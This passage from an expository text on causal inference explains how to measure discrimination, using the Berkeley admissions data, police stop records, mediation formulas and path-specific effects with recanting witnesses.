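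Bhadane and colleagues tested the inequalities on data from the six largest departments. They drew a million samples from the distributions that the data make plausible, and none violated an inequality. Given the assumptions, a violation would have counted against the university, but finding none does not clear it, because models with and without a direct effect of sex can both satisfy the inequalities. Bhadane and colleagues also proved that, when sex and admission are both binary, a model without a direct effect can generate any distribution that satisfies the inequalities. They conclude that these data cannot settle whether the Berkeley decisions were fair.

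The table of counts shows that, given where people applied, no set of decisions at Berkeley could have failed the test. Department C has the largest sum, about 26 percent, because 4.5 percent of all the men applied there and were admitted, and 21.3 percent of all the women applied there and were rejected. Only 12 percent of the men and 32 percent of the women applied to C, so even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would have been 44 percent, far below 100. The other five departments attracted even smaller combined shares. Three columns of data can establish little once hidden causes are allowed, and passing the test is no evidence about how the committees behaved.

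The same doubt applies to findings against a department. If hidden causes are possible, department A's gap in favour of women no longer proves that sex had an influence, because the few women who applied there may have been better prepared than the men. Bhadane and colleagues found a similar problem in records of 5,239 doctoral students at a large Dutch university, which awarded the distinction *cum laude* to 6.57 percent of men and 3.68 percent of women. The gap persists within academic fields. This would show that sex influenced the awards if field and distinction had no hidden common causes, but if such causes are possible, the data cannot settle whether it did.

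Allowing for hidden causes of any strength is very cautious. An analyst who knows about admissions may have good reason to think that no unrecorded factor could be strong enough to produce a particular gap. Jung and colleagues therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strongly a hidden factor would have to influence the result to overturn it.

### Records that an earlier decision created

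The Berkeley data include the people the committees rejected, but police records usually leave out the people officers noticed but did not stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, showed that this omission can hide discrimination in what officers do after a stop, even if the analyst controls for every factor that makes the encounters differ.

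Suppose officers observe 100 white and 100 minority civilians. In each group, 10 people are committing a serious crime and 20 are behaving in a mildly suspicious way. The officers stop everyone committing a serious crime, but they stop mildly suspicious people only if they belong to a minority. Among the people committing serious crimes, they use force against 4 of the 10 white people and 5 of the 10 minority people. They also use force against 2 of the 20 mildly suspicious minority people.

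Police used force in 4 of 10 recorded stops of white people (40 percent) and 7 of 30 recorded stops of minority people (23 percent). An analyst who compared these rates would wrongly conclude that the police were biased against white people. Controlling for the seriousness of the crime corrects the direction, because in serious cases the rate is 40 percent for white people and 50 percent for minority people. But that difference accounts for only one extra use of force. The two uses of force in mild cases also happened because of race, since officers would not have stopped white people behaving in the same way, so race accounts for three of the seven uses of force against minority people.

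Real records do not show which stops would have happened regardless of the person's race. Knox and colleagues therefore have to assume that officers report every encounter in which they use force, and that officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority person pass. They also assume that force is at least as likely in stops that would happen regardless of race as in stops that happen because of it. They use an estimate from separate research of how many stops of minority civilians were discriminatory.

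With these assumptions, Knox and colleagues reanalyzed a study by the economist Roland Fryer of police use of force in New York. An analysis that ignored bias in the stops would imply that police handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race between 2003 and 2013. Knox and colleagues put the number at about 56,000. They also estimated that 39 percent of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians in the data were discriminatory, compared with 10 percent under the conventional analysis.

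These numbers depend on the assumed share of discriminatory stops, which researchers cannot determine from the stop records. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) explained in *Corrigendum* that a coding error had set this share at 35 percent for Black civilians instead of the intended 32. Correcting the error changes the estimates slightly and does not change the conclusions. Whether a third of these stops were discriminatory matters much more than the three-point error.

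Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, replied that records of this kind can still be enough to answer a narrower question. Their example is a prosecutor who reads an officer's report on an arrested person and decides whether to bring charges. The arrest may have been discriminatory, and there may be no record of the people the officer let go. But the officer perceives the suspect's race before the arrest and the prosecutor perceives it afterward, so the prosecutor's perception cannot have influenced who was arrested. One can therefore ask how the prosecutor would have treated the same arrested people if the report had given a different race.

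Gaebler and colleagues prove that the records answer this question under two conditions. They call the first subset ignorability. Among arrested people whose recorded features X are the same, the race that the prosecutor perceives must be independent of the decisions the prosecutor would make under either perception. This would fail if, for example, prosecutors also read witness statements that the analyst never saw, and such statements were more common in the cases of white suspects. The second condition, overlap, requires that every combination of features in the data occurs among both Black and white suspects. The effect is then the gap in charging rates within each combination, averaged over all the arrested people:

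Σₓ [P(Y = 1 | Black, X = x, arrested) − P(Y = 1 | white, X = x, arrested)] × P(X = x | arrested)

This is the ordinary comparison of similar cases, and it gives the right answer in these circumstances. The analyst needs to know what the prosecutor saw, but not why the officer made the arrest. Gaebler and colleagues applied this approach to about 20,000 felony arrests in a large American county.

Overlap is easier to check than ignorability, because gaps in the data are visible. The selective department in the constructed case had no women with weak qualifications, so the data can't show how it would have treated them. The police example has the same gap, since officers stopped no white people for mildly suspicious behaviour. An analyst can restrict the comparison to cases that overlap, but the result then applies only to those cases.

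The reply also measures only the discrimination that the prosecutor adds. If officers describe the same behaviour as more threatening when a suspect is Black, a prosecutor who faithfully follows their reports will charge more Black suspects and still show no discrimination by this measure. Gaebler and colleagues accept this and distinguish the prosecutor's contribution from the combined effect of arrest and charging. They also concede that the two are difficult to separate when one person makes both decisions, as when an officer stops someone and then uses force. It is hard to imagine changing the officer's perception of race halfway through the encounter. Their argument therefore supports many studies of prosecutors, but Knox and colleagues' criticism of studies of police force largely stands.

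Applicants are a selected group too. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) examine a widely used set of law school records. Most causal models of such data treat sex as independent of all background factors. This implies that if the men who applied had been born female, their grades and test scores would on average have been the same as those of the women who applied. Fawkes and colleagues doubt this because applicants are not a random sample of the population. Sex at birth is close to random in the whole population, but if society discourages women from law, some of the men who applied would never have taken the entrance test if they had been born female.

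They give a starker example of an applicant whose disability halves the hours they can study, but whose grades are still good enough to apply. Without the disability, this person would probably have been outstanding. A model that ignores selection instead predicts that they would have had the record of an average applicant without a disability. The Berkeley equations and the 2025 reanalysis also ignore selection among the women who applied in 1973. Bhadane and colleagues note that allowing for it would only add models that fit the data, so their verdict of undecidable would not change.

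### Controls that stand in for the attribute

Hidden common causes give analysts a reason to control for as much as possible, but a control can also hide the discrimination they are looking for. The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this problem included-variable bias, and Jung and colleagues illustrate it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 United States Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black workers. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement unlawful, regardless of the company's motive.

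Suppose that 60 percent of a company's white workers and 20 percent of its Black workers have diplomas, and that the company promotes half of the workers with diplomas and nobody else. It then promotes 30 percent of white workers and 10 percent of Black workers. Among workers with a diploma, the promotion rate is 50 percent for both races, and among workers without one it is zero for both. A regression that controls for the diploma therefore shows no racial gap, even though the diploma requirement is the practice in dispute. In the causal graph, race influences promotion through the diploma, and holding the diploma fixed blocks that path.

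Lenders could use the same effect to hide intentional discrimination. Under redlining, they refused mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods. Comparing applicants from the same neighbourhood would show lenders treating Black and white applicants alike, because the lenders discriminated by neighbourhood.

An analyst cannot avoid the problem by dropping every variable associated with race. A postcode may be a proxy for race, but it may also be relevant to a loan decision, and leaving it out could then make the analysis show a racial gap where there is no discrimination. Ayres suggested including such variables but limiting their weight in the regression. Jung and colleagues point out that the limit is hard to set.

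One alternative is to compare the outcomes of decisions. The economist Gary Becker proposed that if lenders hold minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority borrowers they accept should repay more often than other borrowers. Jung and colleagues show that this test can mislead. In their example, white applicants have either a 95 or a 50 percent chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99 or a 50 percent chance. A lender who accepts everyone with at least a 90 percent chance applies the same standard to all. Yet 99 percent of the Black borrowers will repay, compared with 95 percent of the white borrowers, so the lender appears to hold Black applicants to a higher standard.

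Jung and colleagues' method, risk-adjusted regression, first uses all the available information, including race, to estimate how likely each person is to be carrying a weapon. It then compares how often police officers search people of different races with the same estimated risk. A neighbourhood or a style of clothing counts only as far as it helps to predict a weapon. But an ordinary regression fully adjusts for anything officers acted on, however little it has to do with weapons.

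They applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated risk. The gaps were substantially larger than in a standard regression with all the available controls, because the extra controls had hidden part of the disparity. The gaps remained when the analysis allowed for different search policies in different places.

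The method still relies on records of stops, so it does not measure discrimination in the decision to stop someone. It also works only if the decision has a clear, measurable purpose, such as finding a weapon or getting a loan repaid. A department choosing doctoral students has several aims, and the Berkeley data measure none of them.

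## Direct, indirect and spurious effects

The gaps within the six Berkeley departments do not show how much of the overall 14-point gap came through the choice of department and how much through the committees' response to sex. To separate the two, we have to consider what would happen if an applicant's sex changed along one channel but not the other.

The total effect of A on Y changes both channels at once. Write Y(a) for the outcome a person would have if an intervention set A to a, and E for the average over everyone. When Y is 1 for admission and 0 for rejection, that average is an admission rate. Then

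Total effect = E[Y(a₁)] − E[Y(a₀)]

Here a₀ stands for women and a₁ for men, or for the groups coded 0 and 1 in other examples. Every effect below is a change from a₀ to a₁, so a positive number means an advantage for men. Published work differs on the direction of the change, but all figures below follow this convention.

### Treated as a man, applying as a woman

The simplest way to isolate the direct channel is to send everyone to the same department m and then change their sex. This gives the controlled direct effect:

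Controlled direct effect at m = E[Y(a₁, m)] − E[Y(a₀, m)]

Each department has its own controlled direct effect. If department and admission have no hidden common cause, these effects equal the departmental gaps, which range from −20 points in department A to +4 in department E. Each effect describes what would happen if every applicant were sent to the same department, which few people ask about because nobody proposes doing that. There is no corresponding controlled indirect effect. Holding the department fixed blocks the path through the department, but the model has no variable that can be held fixed to block the arrow from sex to admission.

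Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) solved both problems by letting each person keep the mediator value they would naturally have had. For a woman applying to Berkeley, the natural direct effect is the change in her result if the committee treated her as a man but she still applied where she did. Her natural indirect effect is the change in her result if the committee still treated her as a woman but she applied where she would have applied had she been a man.

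In symbols, M(a₀) is the department a person would choose as a woman, and Y(a₁, M(a₀)) is the result that person would get if treated as a man in that department. The second expression is a nested counterfactual, because it has one "what if" inside another. Averaged over everyone, the two effects are

Natural direct effect = E[Y(a₁, M(a₀))] − E[Y(a₀)]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(a₀, M(a₁))] − E[Y(a₀)]

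The rejected woman from the invented university applied to the humanities but would have applied to science if she were a man. If the committee treats her as a man in the humanities, it still rejects her, so her direct effect is 0. If it treats her as a woman in science, it admits her, so her indirect effect is 1.

The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, which helps them only in combination with aspirin. If the patient gets the drug but takes no aspirin, as they would without the drug, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If their aspirin is fixed at a positive dose, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is nonzero.

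In 1996, an American appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and everything else the same. Pearl argues that the natural direct effect matches this test. "Everything else" means the qualifications the employee actually had, not a level chosen by an analyst. The natural indirect effect predicts, from existing data, how much effect sex would still have if a university removed every sign of it from its files. Any remaining effect would have to run through the mediators.

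An effect is direct only relative to the mediators listed in the model. If the model also contained the interviewer's impression of the applicant, part of the effect now counted as direct would become indirect. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that if an analyst listed every intermediate variable, the direct effect would always be zero.

### The mediation formula

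Nobody ever sees Y(a₁, M(a₀)), because nobody is a man to the committee and a woman when choosing a department. The average can still be calculated from ordinary records under these assumptions:

| Assumption | In symbols | At Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | M = M(a) if A = a, and Y = Y(a, m) if A = a and M = m | The model gives applicants their real results when it uses their real sex and department |
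| No hidden common cause of A and the other variables | M(a) and Y(a, m) are independent of A | Men and women have the same mix of background factors |
| No hidden common cause of M and Y | Y(a, m) is independent of M(a) among people with A = a | Men who chose a department would fare there as other men would, and likewise for women |
| Overlap | P(m \| a₁) > 0 wherever P(m \| a₀) > 0 | Men applied to every department that women applied to |
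| Cross-world independence | Y(a₁, m) is independent of M(a₀) | Where people would apply as women gives no clue to how they would fare as men in any given department |

The derivation takes three lines:

E[Y(a₁, M(a₀))] = Σₘ E[Y(a₁, m) | M(a₀) = m] × P(M(a₀) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y(a₁, m)] × P(M(a₀) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y | a₁, m] × P(m | a₀)

The opening line only sorts people by the department they would choose as women. Cross-world independence then allows us to drop the condition M(a₀) = m. In the last line, the assumptions about common causes and consistency replace both hypothetical quantities with recorded ones: men's admission rate in each department, and the share of women who applied there. Subtracting women's actual admission rate, broken down by department in the same way, gives the mediation formula for the direct effect:

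Natural direct effect = Σₘ [E(Y | a₁, m) − E(Y | a₀, m)] × P(m | a₀)

This is the average of the departmental gaps, weighted by where women applied. The same reasoning with the roles of a₀ and a₁ exchanged in the nested counterfactual gives the indirect effect:

Natural indirect effect = Σₘ E(Y | a₀, m) × [P(m | a₁) − P(m | a₀)]

If an assumption fails, the formula still produces a number, but the wrong one. In the earlier case of the hidden 20-point penalty, treating the women as men would have raised their overall admission rate from 70 to 80 percent, a direct effect of 10 points. The formula gives zero because the applicants' unrecorded strength influences both department and admission.

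An analyst could in principle rule out that kind of error by recording strength or by assigning departments at random. Cross-world independence, by contrast, relates how a person would fare as a man to what the same person would choose as a woman. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) points out that the two can never be observed together, because they come from conflicting interventions. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) therefore describes the assumption as untestable even with experimental data. Checking it would require observing each person under one condition, restoring everything to its starting state, and observing them again under the other.

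In a constructed example of what can go wrong, half of all applicants are bold and half are timid. If they were women, all the bold applicants would apply to science and all the timid ones to the humanities. If they were men, half of each type would apply to each field. Committees admit half of the women in both fields and half of the men in the humanities, regardless of temperament. In science, they admit 80 percent of bold men and 20 percent of timid men.

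If temperament is not in the records, every admission rate an auditor can calculate is 50 percent, and the formula gives a direct effect of zero. The rates would also all be 50 percent if sex and department were both randomly assigned. But if the committees treated women as they treat men, the bold women in science would have an 80 percent chance of admission and the timid women in the humanities a 50 percent chance, for an average of 65 percent. The true direct effect is therefore 15 points. Temperament influences only the department among women and only admission among men, so it is not an ordinary common cause.

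In *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, Andrews and Didelez (2020) give a medical case with the same structure. A gene slows walking only in people who have not had knee surgery, and worsens scarring only in people who have. They simulated 327,680 versions of this case. With a yes-or-no outcome and effects of plausible size, the formula was wrong by at most about 4 percentage points. An error of that size can still matter, since in one of the worst cases the true direct effect was −5.5 points and the formula gave −1.7. With effects they considered implausibly large, the error reached 18 points.

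Models with independent background factors, such as the three equations for Berkeley, always satisfy cross-world independence. An analyst who adopts such a model therefore accepts this assumption, often without noticing. Andrews and Didelez recommend defending it separately. The assumption also fails when A influences a variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome, even if that variable is recorded. At Berkeley, mathematical preparation could be such a variable (see the next section).

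### The six departments

Suppose for now that all of the assumptions hold for Berkeley. The calculation needs only the number of men and women who applied to each department and the number it admitted. *A project completed from Datacamp.com*, an exercise based on the R data set, prints the exact counts. Combining each sex's admission rates with each sex's choice of departments gives four overall rates:

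| Committees treat applicants as | Applicants choose departments as | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Women | 30.4% (women's actual rate) |
| Men | Women | 30.2% |
| Women | Men | 51.6% |
| Men | Men | 44.5% (men's actual rate) |

If each department had admitted women at its rate for men, the departments would have admitted 555 of the 1,835 women instead of 557. The natural direct effect, which is the average change in these women's chance of admission if the committees had treated them as men, is therefore about zero.

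Conversely, if each department had admitted men at its rate for women, about 1,389 of the 2,691 men would have got in instead of 1,198, an increase of 7 percentage points. Among the men, therefore, the committees' response to sex favored women.

Both calculations average the same six departmental gaps but weight them differently. Only 6 percent of the women applied to department A, so its 20-point gap in women's favour has little weight in their average, and the men's small leads in departments C and E offset it. Among the men, 31 percent applied to department A, which alone accounts for 6 of the 7 points. The earlier University of Pennsylvania calculation gave both sexes the same distribution of applications, and its 4-point advantage for women falls between the two results.

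The 7-point figure is also less certain than the zero. It uses the results of 133 women in departments A and B to predict how 1,385 men would have fared there. Sampling error alone gives the figure a range of roughly 2 to 12 points.

The table also shows why the total effect is not the sum of the direct and indirect effects. If women applied to the departments men chose but were still treated as women, their admission rate would rise by 21 points, which is the natural indirect effect. The direct effect is zero, so the two sum to 21, but the total effect is only 14. The sum is too large because women's advantage in department A matters much more once 31 percent of them apply there. The total effect also involves treating them as men, which removes that advantage.

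The total effect can also be large when the direct and indirect effects are both zero. Suppose a university admits half of the men who apply to science and nobody else, and every applicant would choose science as a man and the humanities as a woman. The total effect of sex on admission is then 50 percentage points. The direct effect is zero because women who apply to the humanities would be rejected even if the committee treated them as men. The indirect effect is zero because women would also be rejected if they applied to science and the committee still treated them as women.

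The correct relationship, which Pearl proved, combines effects in opposite directions:

Total effect = direct effect from a₀ to a₁ − indirect effect from a₁ to a₀

At Berkeley, the indirect effect from men to women is the change from 44.5 to 30.2 percent, or −14 points. Subtracting this from the direct effect of 0 gives the gap of 14 points. The calculation goes from the top row of the table to the bottom one in two steps, first changing how committees treat the applicants and then changing where they apply. In the other order, changing where they apply adds 21 points and changing how committees treat them subtracts 7. Both orders are valid, so the direct part of the gap is either 0 or −7, depending on which change comes first. For a complaint that committees harmed the women who applied, the relevant answer is 0, because that calculation keeps those women in the departments they chose. The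 two orders agree if the effect of sex is the same in every department, as in the invented university.

If only the assumption of cross-world independence is dropped, the data allow a range of direct effects instead of a single figure. Andrews and Didelez give a formula for this range, due to Robins and Richardson. Their version is for a mediator with two values, but extending its sums to Berkeley's six departments gives a range from −30 to +57 points. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) notes that these earlier bounds are valid but may be wider than necessary. The ends of the range require far-fetched coincidences. At the lower end, every woman would have chosen a department that would have rejected her had she been a man. But the counts do not rule out such patterns, so the precise figure of zero depends on cross-world independence.

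The figure of 30.2 percent has a more modest interpretation that doesn't require cross-world independence. It is the admission rate that would result if the committees treated everyone as men and a lottery assigned applicants to departments in the proportions women chose. Andrews and Didelez describe effects of this kind, called interventional effects, as a way to avoid assumptions that no experiment could test. However, the lottery ignores which woman chose which department, and the court's question was about individual choices.

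### Adding common causes

So far, we have assumed that nothing influences both sex and admission. The same assumption is often unrealistic for other protected attributes. In the earlier example of religion and regional schools, neither a direct nor an indirect effect can explain any of the gap.

*Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) extended the split to cover such cases. Plečko and Bareinboim later built a general template around this split, the standard fairness model, which sorts all variables into four groups. One of their examples is COMPAS, software that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending.

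| Group | Contents | In the COMPAS example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The protected attribute | Race |
| Z | Variables that A does not influence but that may be associated with it | Age and sex |
| M | Variables that A may influence and that may influence the outcome | Juvenile offences, prior offences, degree of charge |
| Y | The outcome | Prediction of high risk |

Z may influence M and Y, A may influence M and Y, and M may influence Y. Apart from the association between A and Z, the model allows no hidden common causes between groups. It leaves the arrows within a group unspecified, and Plečko and Bareinboim prove that these arrows don't change the effects defined here. An analyst therefore doesn't have to decide whether prior offences influence the degree of charge.

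Deciding which group a variable belongs to is harder. Plečko and Bareinboim list postcodes among the variables that could belong to Z. In Zhang and Bareinboim's main example, believers choose to live near religious institutions, so an applicant's location belongs to M. Reclassifying location from M to Z would turn an indirect effect into a spurious one without changing any data.

Given the four groups, the observed gap splits into three steps. Start with the actual rate of the group a₀. Treat its members as a₁ while leaving their mediators alone, and the change is the direct effect. Then let their mediators change as well, which adds the indirect effect. These people now have the attribute a₁ in every respect, but they still have their own backgrounds. Replacing them with the real members of a₁ gives the spurious effect:

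Direct = E[Y(a₁, M(a₀)) | a₀] − E[Y | a₀]

Indirect = E[Y(a₁) | a₀] − E[Y(a₁, M(a₀)) | a₀]

Spurious = E[Y | a₁] − E[Y(a₁) | a₀]

Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the three effects always add up to the observed gap, E[Y | a₁] − E[Y | a₀]. The condition "| a₀" means that the average covers only people who actually belong to group a₀. The indirect effect here is measured with A already set to a₁, so at Berkeley it is 14 points, not 21.

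The published formula looks different because Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, measure the indirect and spurious effects from a₁ to a₀. They therefore write the gap as the direct effect minus the indirect effect minus the spurious effect. Zhang and Bareinboim label the advantaged group 0, which reverses every sign. The quantities are the same, but a reader who puts numbers from one paper into another's formula can easily mistake an advantage for a penalty.

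Under the standard fairness model, including its independent background factors, ordinary records are enough to calculate all three effects:

Direct = Σ [E(Y | a₁, m, z) − E(Y | a₀, m, z)] × P(m | a₀, z) × P(z | a₀)

Indirect = Σ E(Y | a₁, m, z) × [P(m | a₁, z) − P(m | a₀, z)] × P(z | a₀)

Spurious = Σ E(Y | a₁, m, z) × P(m | a₁, z) × [P(z | a₁) − P(z | a₀)]

The sums run over all values of m and z. Without Z, the first line reduces to the mediation formula and the spurious effect is zero.

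With small changes, the religion example shows all three effects. As before, 80 percent of the members of religion A = 1 and 20 percent of everyone else grew up in the region with good schools. Now 50 percent of the members and 30 percent of the others apply to science, wherever they grew up. The chance of admission is 20 percent, plus 40 points for growing up in the region with good schools, 20 for applying to science and 5 for belonging to the religion. The university then admits 67 percent of members and 34 percent of others. Of the 33-point gap, 5 points are direct, 4 are indirect (0.2 times the 20-point difference in applying to science) and 24 are spurious (0.4 times the 60-point difference in growing up in that region). If the committees treated everyone as a member, 28 points of the gap would remain.

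The spurious part of the gap is the part that the attribute did not cause. It is still real and can be harmful. Zhang and Bareinboim describe a company that hires only people with higher education, in a society where education makes people less religious. The gap in hiring between believers and non-believers is as large as it can be, yet the total, direct and indirect effects of religion are all zero, so a test that measured only these effects would miss the gap.

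### Effects that cancel

Since the observed gap is a sum, large effects can leave a small gap or none. In a model from a lecture by Plečko and Bareinboim, a company bases salaries on performance, but its executives also favour men, perhaps unconsciously. In this model, being a man lowers a person's performance score by one unit. Each unit of performance adds one unit of pay, and the executives add one unit for men. Take a woman with a score of 10 and a salary of 10:

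| Treated as | Performance score | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A woman | 10, as a woman | 10 |
| A man | 10, as a woman | 11 |
| A man | 9, as a man | 10 |

For every employee, the direct effect of sex is +1 and the indirect effect is −1, so the total effect is zero and the company pays men and women the same on average. An audit of average pay would find no difference, although the executives pay a woman less than a man with the same score. The effects also cancelled at the university that admitted 55 percent of each sex, where the direct effect was −14 points and the indirect effect was +14.

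Large effects can cancel each other. In one simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, the direct and indirect effects were each about 80 points, in opposite directions, and the observed gap was less than 1 point. A spurious effect can also cancel an indirect one. Another of Plečko and Bareinboim's models has no direct effect, and its indirect effect of 14 points offsets a spurious effect of the same size, so there is no gap.

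Splitting the gap into three effects reveals these cases, but each effect is an average over people, so opposite effects in different groups can still cancel out. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with a start-up that prefers men among younger applicants and women among older ones, by 20 points each way. Half of the population is young, so the natural direct effect is exactly zero. Averaging only over the women who applied gives 3.6 points in favour of men, because more than half of the women in this model are young. Only separate calculations for younger and older applicants show the full 20 points. Berkeley's direct effect of about zero is likewise an average over departments with gaps in opposite directions.

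## Effects along chosen paths, and when data can reveal them

The natural indirect effect combines all of the protected attribute's influence on the outcome that passes through mediators. This is too coarse when only some of those mediators are proper grounds for the decision. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hiring for a physically demanding job. Gender influences physical strength, which the employer has reason to consider. It also influences how many children applicants have, and rejecting women on that ground is discriminatory.

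Suppose an applicant's chance of getting such a job is 20 percent, plus 50 points for passing a strength test, minus 10 for having children and plus 5 for being a man. Of the women who apply, 40 percent pass the test and 50 percent have children. Of the men, 80 percent pass and 10 percent have children. The employer then hires 35 percent of the women and 64 percent of the men. Of the 29-point gap, 5 points are direct and 24 are indirect, 20 through strength and 4 through children. Someone who accepts strength but not children as a reason for rejection would object to 9 points, the 5 direct points plus the 4 through children. Those 9 points can't be calculated from the direct and indirect totals alone.

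A path-specific effect is the effect of A on Y carried by a chosen set of paths while all other paths keep their baseline values. Choosing only the arrow A → Y gives the natural direct effect, and choosing all the other paths gives the natural indirect effect. The 9 points are the effect along the direct arrow and the path through children.

### The admissions graph

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) uses a graph of college admissions with two indirect paths. Race (A) influences applicants' educational opportunities before college (E). Opportunities influence both academic preparation (M) and the score on an admissions test (T), and preparation also influences the score. The committee sees only race and the test score when it makes its decision (D, which plays the role of Y).

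| Path | What it may carry | How a committee might regard it |
|---|---|---|
| A → D | The committee's own response to race | A separate question |
| A → E → T → D | Access to test coaching, cultural bias in the test | Suspect |
| A → E → M → T → D | Actual academic preparation | Accepted |

To compute the effect along the suspect path in a model whose equations are known:

1. Put the variables in an order in which each comes after its causes: A, E, M, T, D.
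2. Set A to the baseline a₀, work through the equations in that order and record every value.
3. Work through them again with the same background factors. Pass the changed value, the one that follows from a₁, along every arrow on the chosen path. Pass the recorded baseline value along every other arrow.
4. Subtract the baseline D from the new D, and average over all applicants.

Some made-up linear equations show the procedure at work. Let D be a rating instead of a yes-or-no decision, let A = 1 for the group with better opportunities, and suppose that the committee ignores race itself:

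- E = A + U_E
- M = 0.8 × E + U_M
- T = 0.5 × E + 0.5 × M + U_T
- D = T

For an applicant with A = 0, U_E = 2, U_M = 0.4 and U_T = 0, E, M, T and D all equal 2 at baseline.

| Paths that carry the change | E used for T | E used for M | M | T and D | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Suspect path | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Accepted path | 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

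In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. For every applicant, the effect is 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 along the suspect path and 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4 along the accepted one.

Path-specific fairness turns this calculation into a requirement. As Nilforoshan and colleagues define it, the baseline is each applicant's actual race. Among applicants who share certain chosen features, the average decision must stay the same when race changes along the suspect path only. (They also prove that such constraints can leave everyone worse off, which the section on building predictors takes up.)

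### The recanting witness

To isolate the suspect path, the procedure used E = 3 for the test score and E = 2 for preparation. This is easy when the equations are known, but no real applicant has two levels of opportunity at once. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like E a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. A chosen path runs from A through the witness to the outcome, and another path from the witness to the outcome is not in the chosen set.

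They proved that when a recanting witness exists, neither records nor experiments can determine the effect without further assumptions about the equations. To do this, they constructed two models that give the same results in every possible experiment but different values for the effect. The version below applies their models to the admissions graph and swaps the two groups. Opportunities are either good or poor, and there are three equally common types of applicant.

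| Type of applicant | Opportunities as a₀ | As a₁, reversal model | As a₁, no-loss model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Poor | Good |
| 2 | Poor | Good | Good |
| 3 | Poor | Good | Poor |

In both models, a third of applicants would have good opportunities as members of group a₀, and two-thirds would as members of group a₁. The remaining equations are the same in both, so even an experiment that set everyone's race could not tell the models apart. Preparation is strong if opportunities are good and weak if they are poor. Applicants with good opportunities or strong preparation always get a high score, and the rest have a 50 percent chance of one. The college admits everyone with a high score.

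With everyone at a₀, the college admits all applicants of type 1 and half of the others, or 67 percent overall. Changing race to a₁ along the suspect path only leaves preparation as it was, but the score now responds to opportunities under a₁. In the reversal model, every applicant then has either strong preparation or good opportunities, and the college admits 100 percent. In the no-loss model, applicants of type 3 have neither, and the college admits 83 percent. The effect is 33 percentage points in the reversal model and 17 in the no-loss model.

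To choose between these numbers, an analyst would need to know how many people would have poor opportunities whichever group they belonged to. The cross-world independence that supported the mediation formula does not help, because it concerned two different variables with separate background factors, whereas E under a₀ and E under a₁ are the same variable for the same person and share the factor U_E. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) confirms that the problem remains even if all background factors are independent.

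If no witness exists and the background factors are independent, the effect can be computed from data. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* gives an equivalent test that is easier to apply, which requires each arrow out of A to carry only one value. In the hiring example, separate arrows run from gender to the decision, to strength and to children, so an analyst can compute the effect along any combination of them. The admissions graph fails the test because the suspect and accepted paths both begin with the arrow A → E, which would have to carry a₁ for one path and a₀ for the other.

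The witness can be hard to spot without drawing the graph. Avin and colleagues describe a model of the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Researchers can compute how AZT would affect survival if painkiller use stayed as it would be without AZT, but they cannot do the same for antibiotics. Pneumonia is a witness because it affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, whereas headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

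Hidden common causes make the test stricter. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) extends the test by replacing the single witness with a "recanting district", a group of variables linked by hidden causes.

### Assumptions that rescue the effect

The linear example avoids the problem because the equation for T adds the contributions of E and M. The average of 0.5 × E(a₁) + 0.5 × M(a₀) is therefore half the average of E(a₁) plus half the average of M(a₀). Each average involves only one value of A, so an analyst can estimate them separately without knowing which values of E(a₁) and M(a₀) occur together in the same person.

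The same thing happens with the three types of applicant if we use an additive rule for scores, in which the chance of a high score is 40 percent, plus 30 percentage points for good opportunities and 30 for strong preparation. In both models, the college then admits 60 percent at baseline and 70 percent after a change along the suspect path.

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much linearity this requires. The outcome equation must be linear, with no term that multiplies the witness by the later mediator, but opportunities may influence preparation in any way. If the equation does include a term such as E × M, the effect depends on the average of E(a₁) × M(a₀), which data alone cannot reveal. The effect can still be determined under the stronger assumption that all the equations are linear and a change of race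 shifts everyone's opportunities by the same amount, because E(a₁) then follows from E(a₀) for each person.

When E has only two values, assuming that nobody would have worse opportunities in group a₁ than in group a₀ is enough to settle the answer. This excludes the reversal model, in which the change makes applicants of type 1 worse off, and leaves 17 points as the only possible answer. Many people would find the assumption reasonable for race and schooling, but no data can confirm it.

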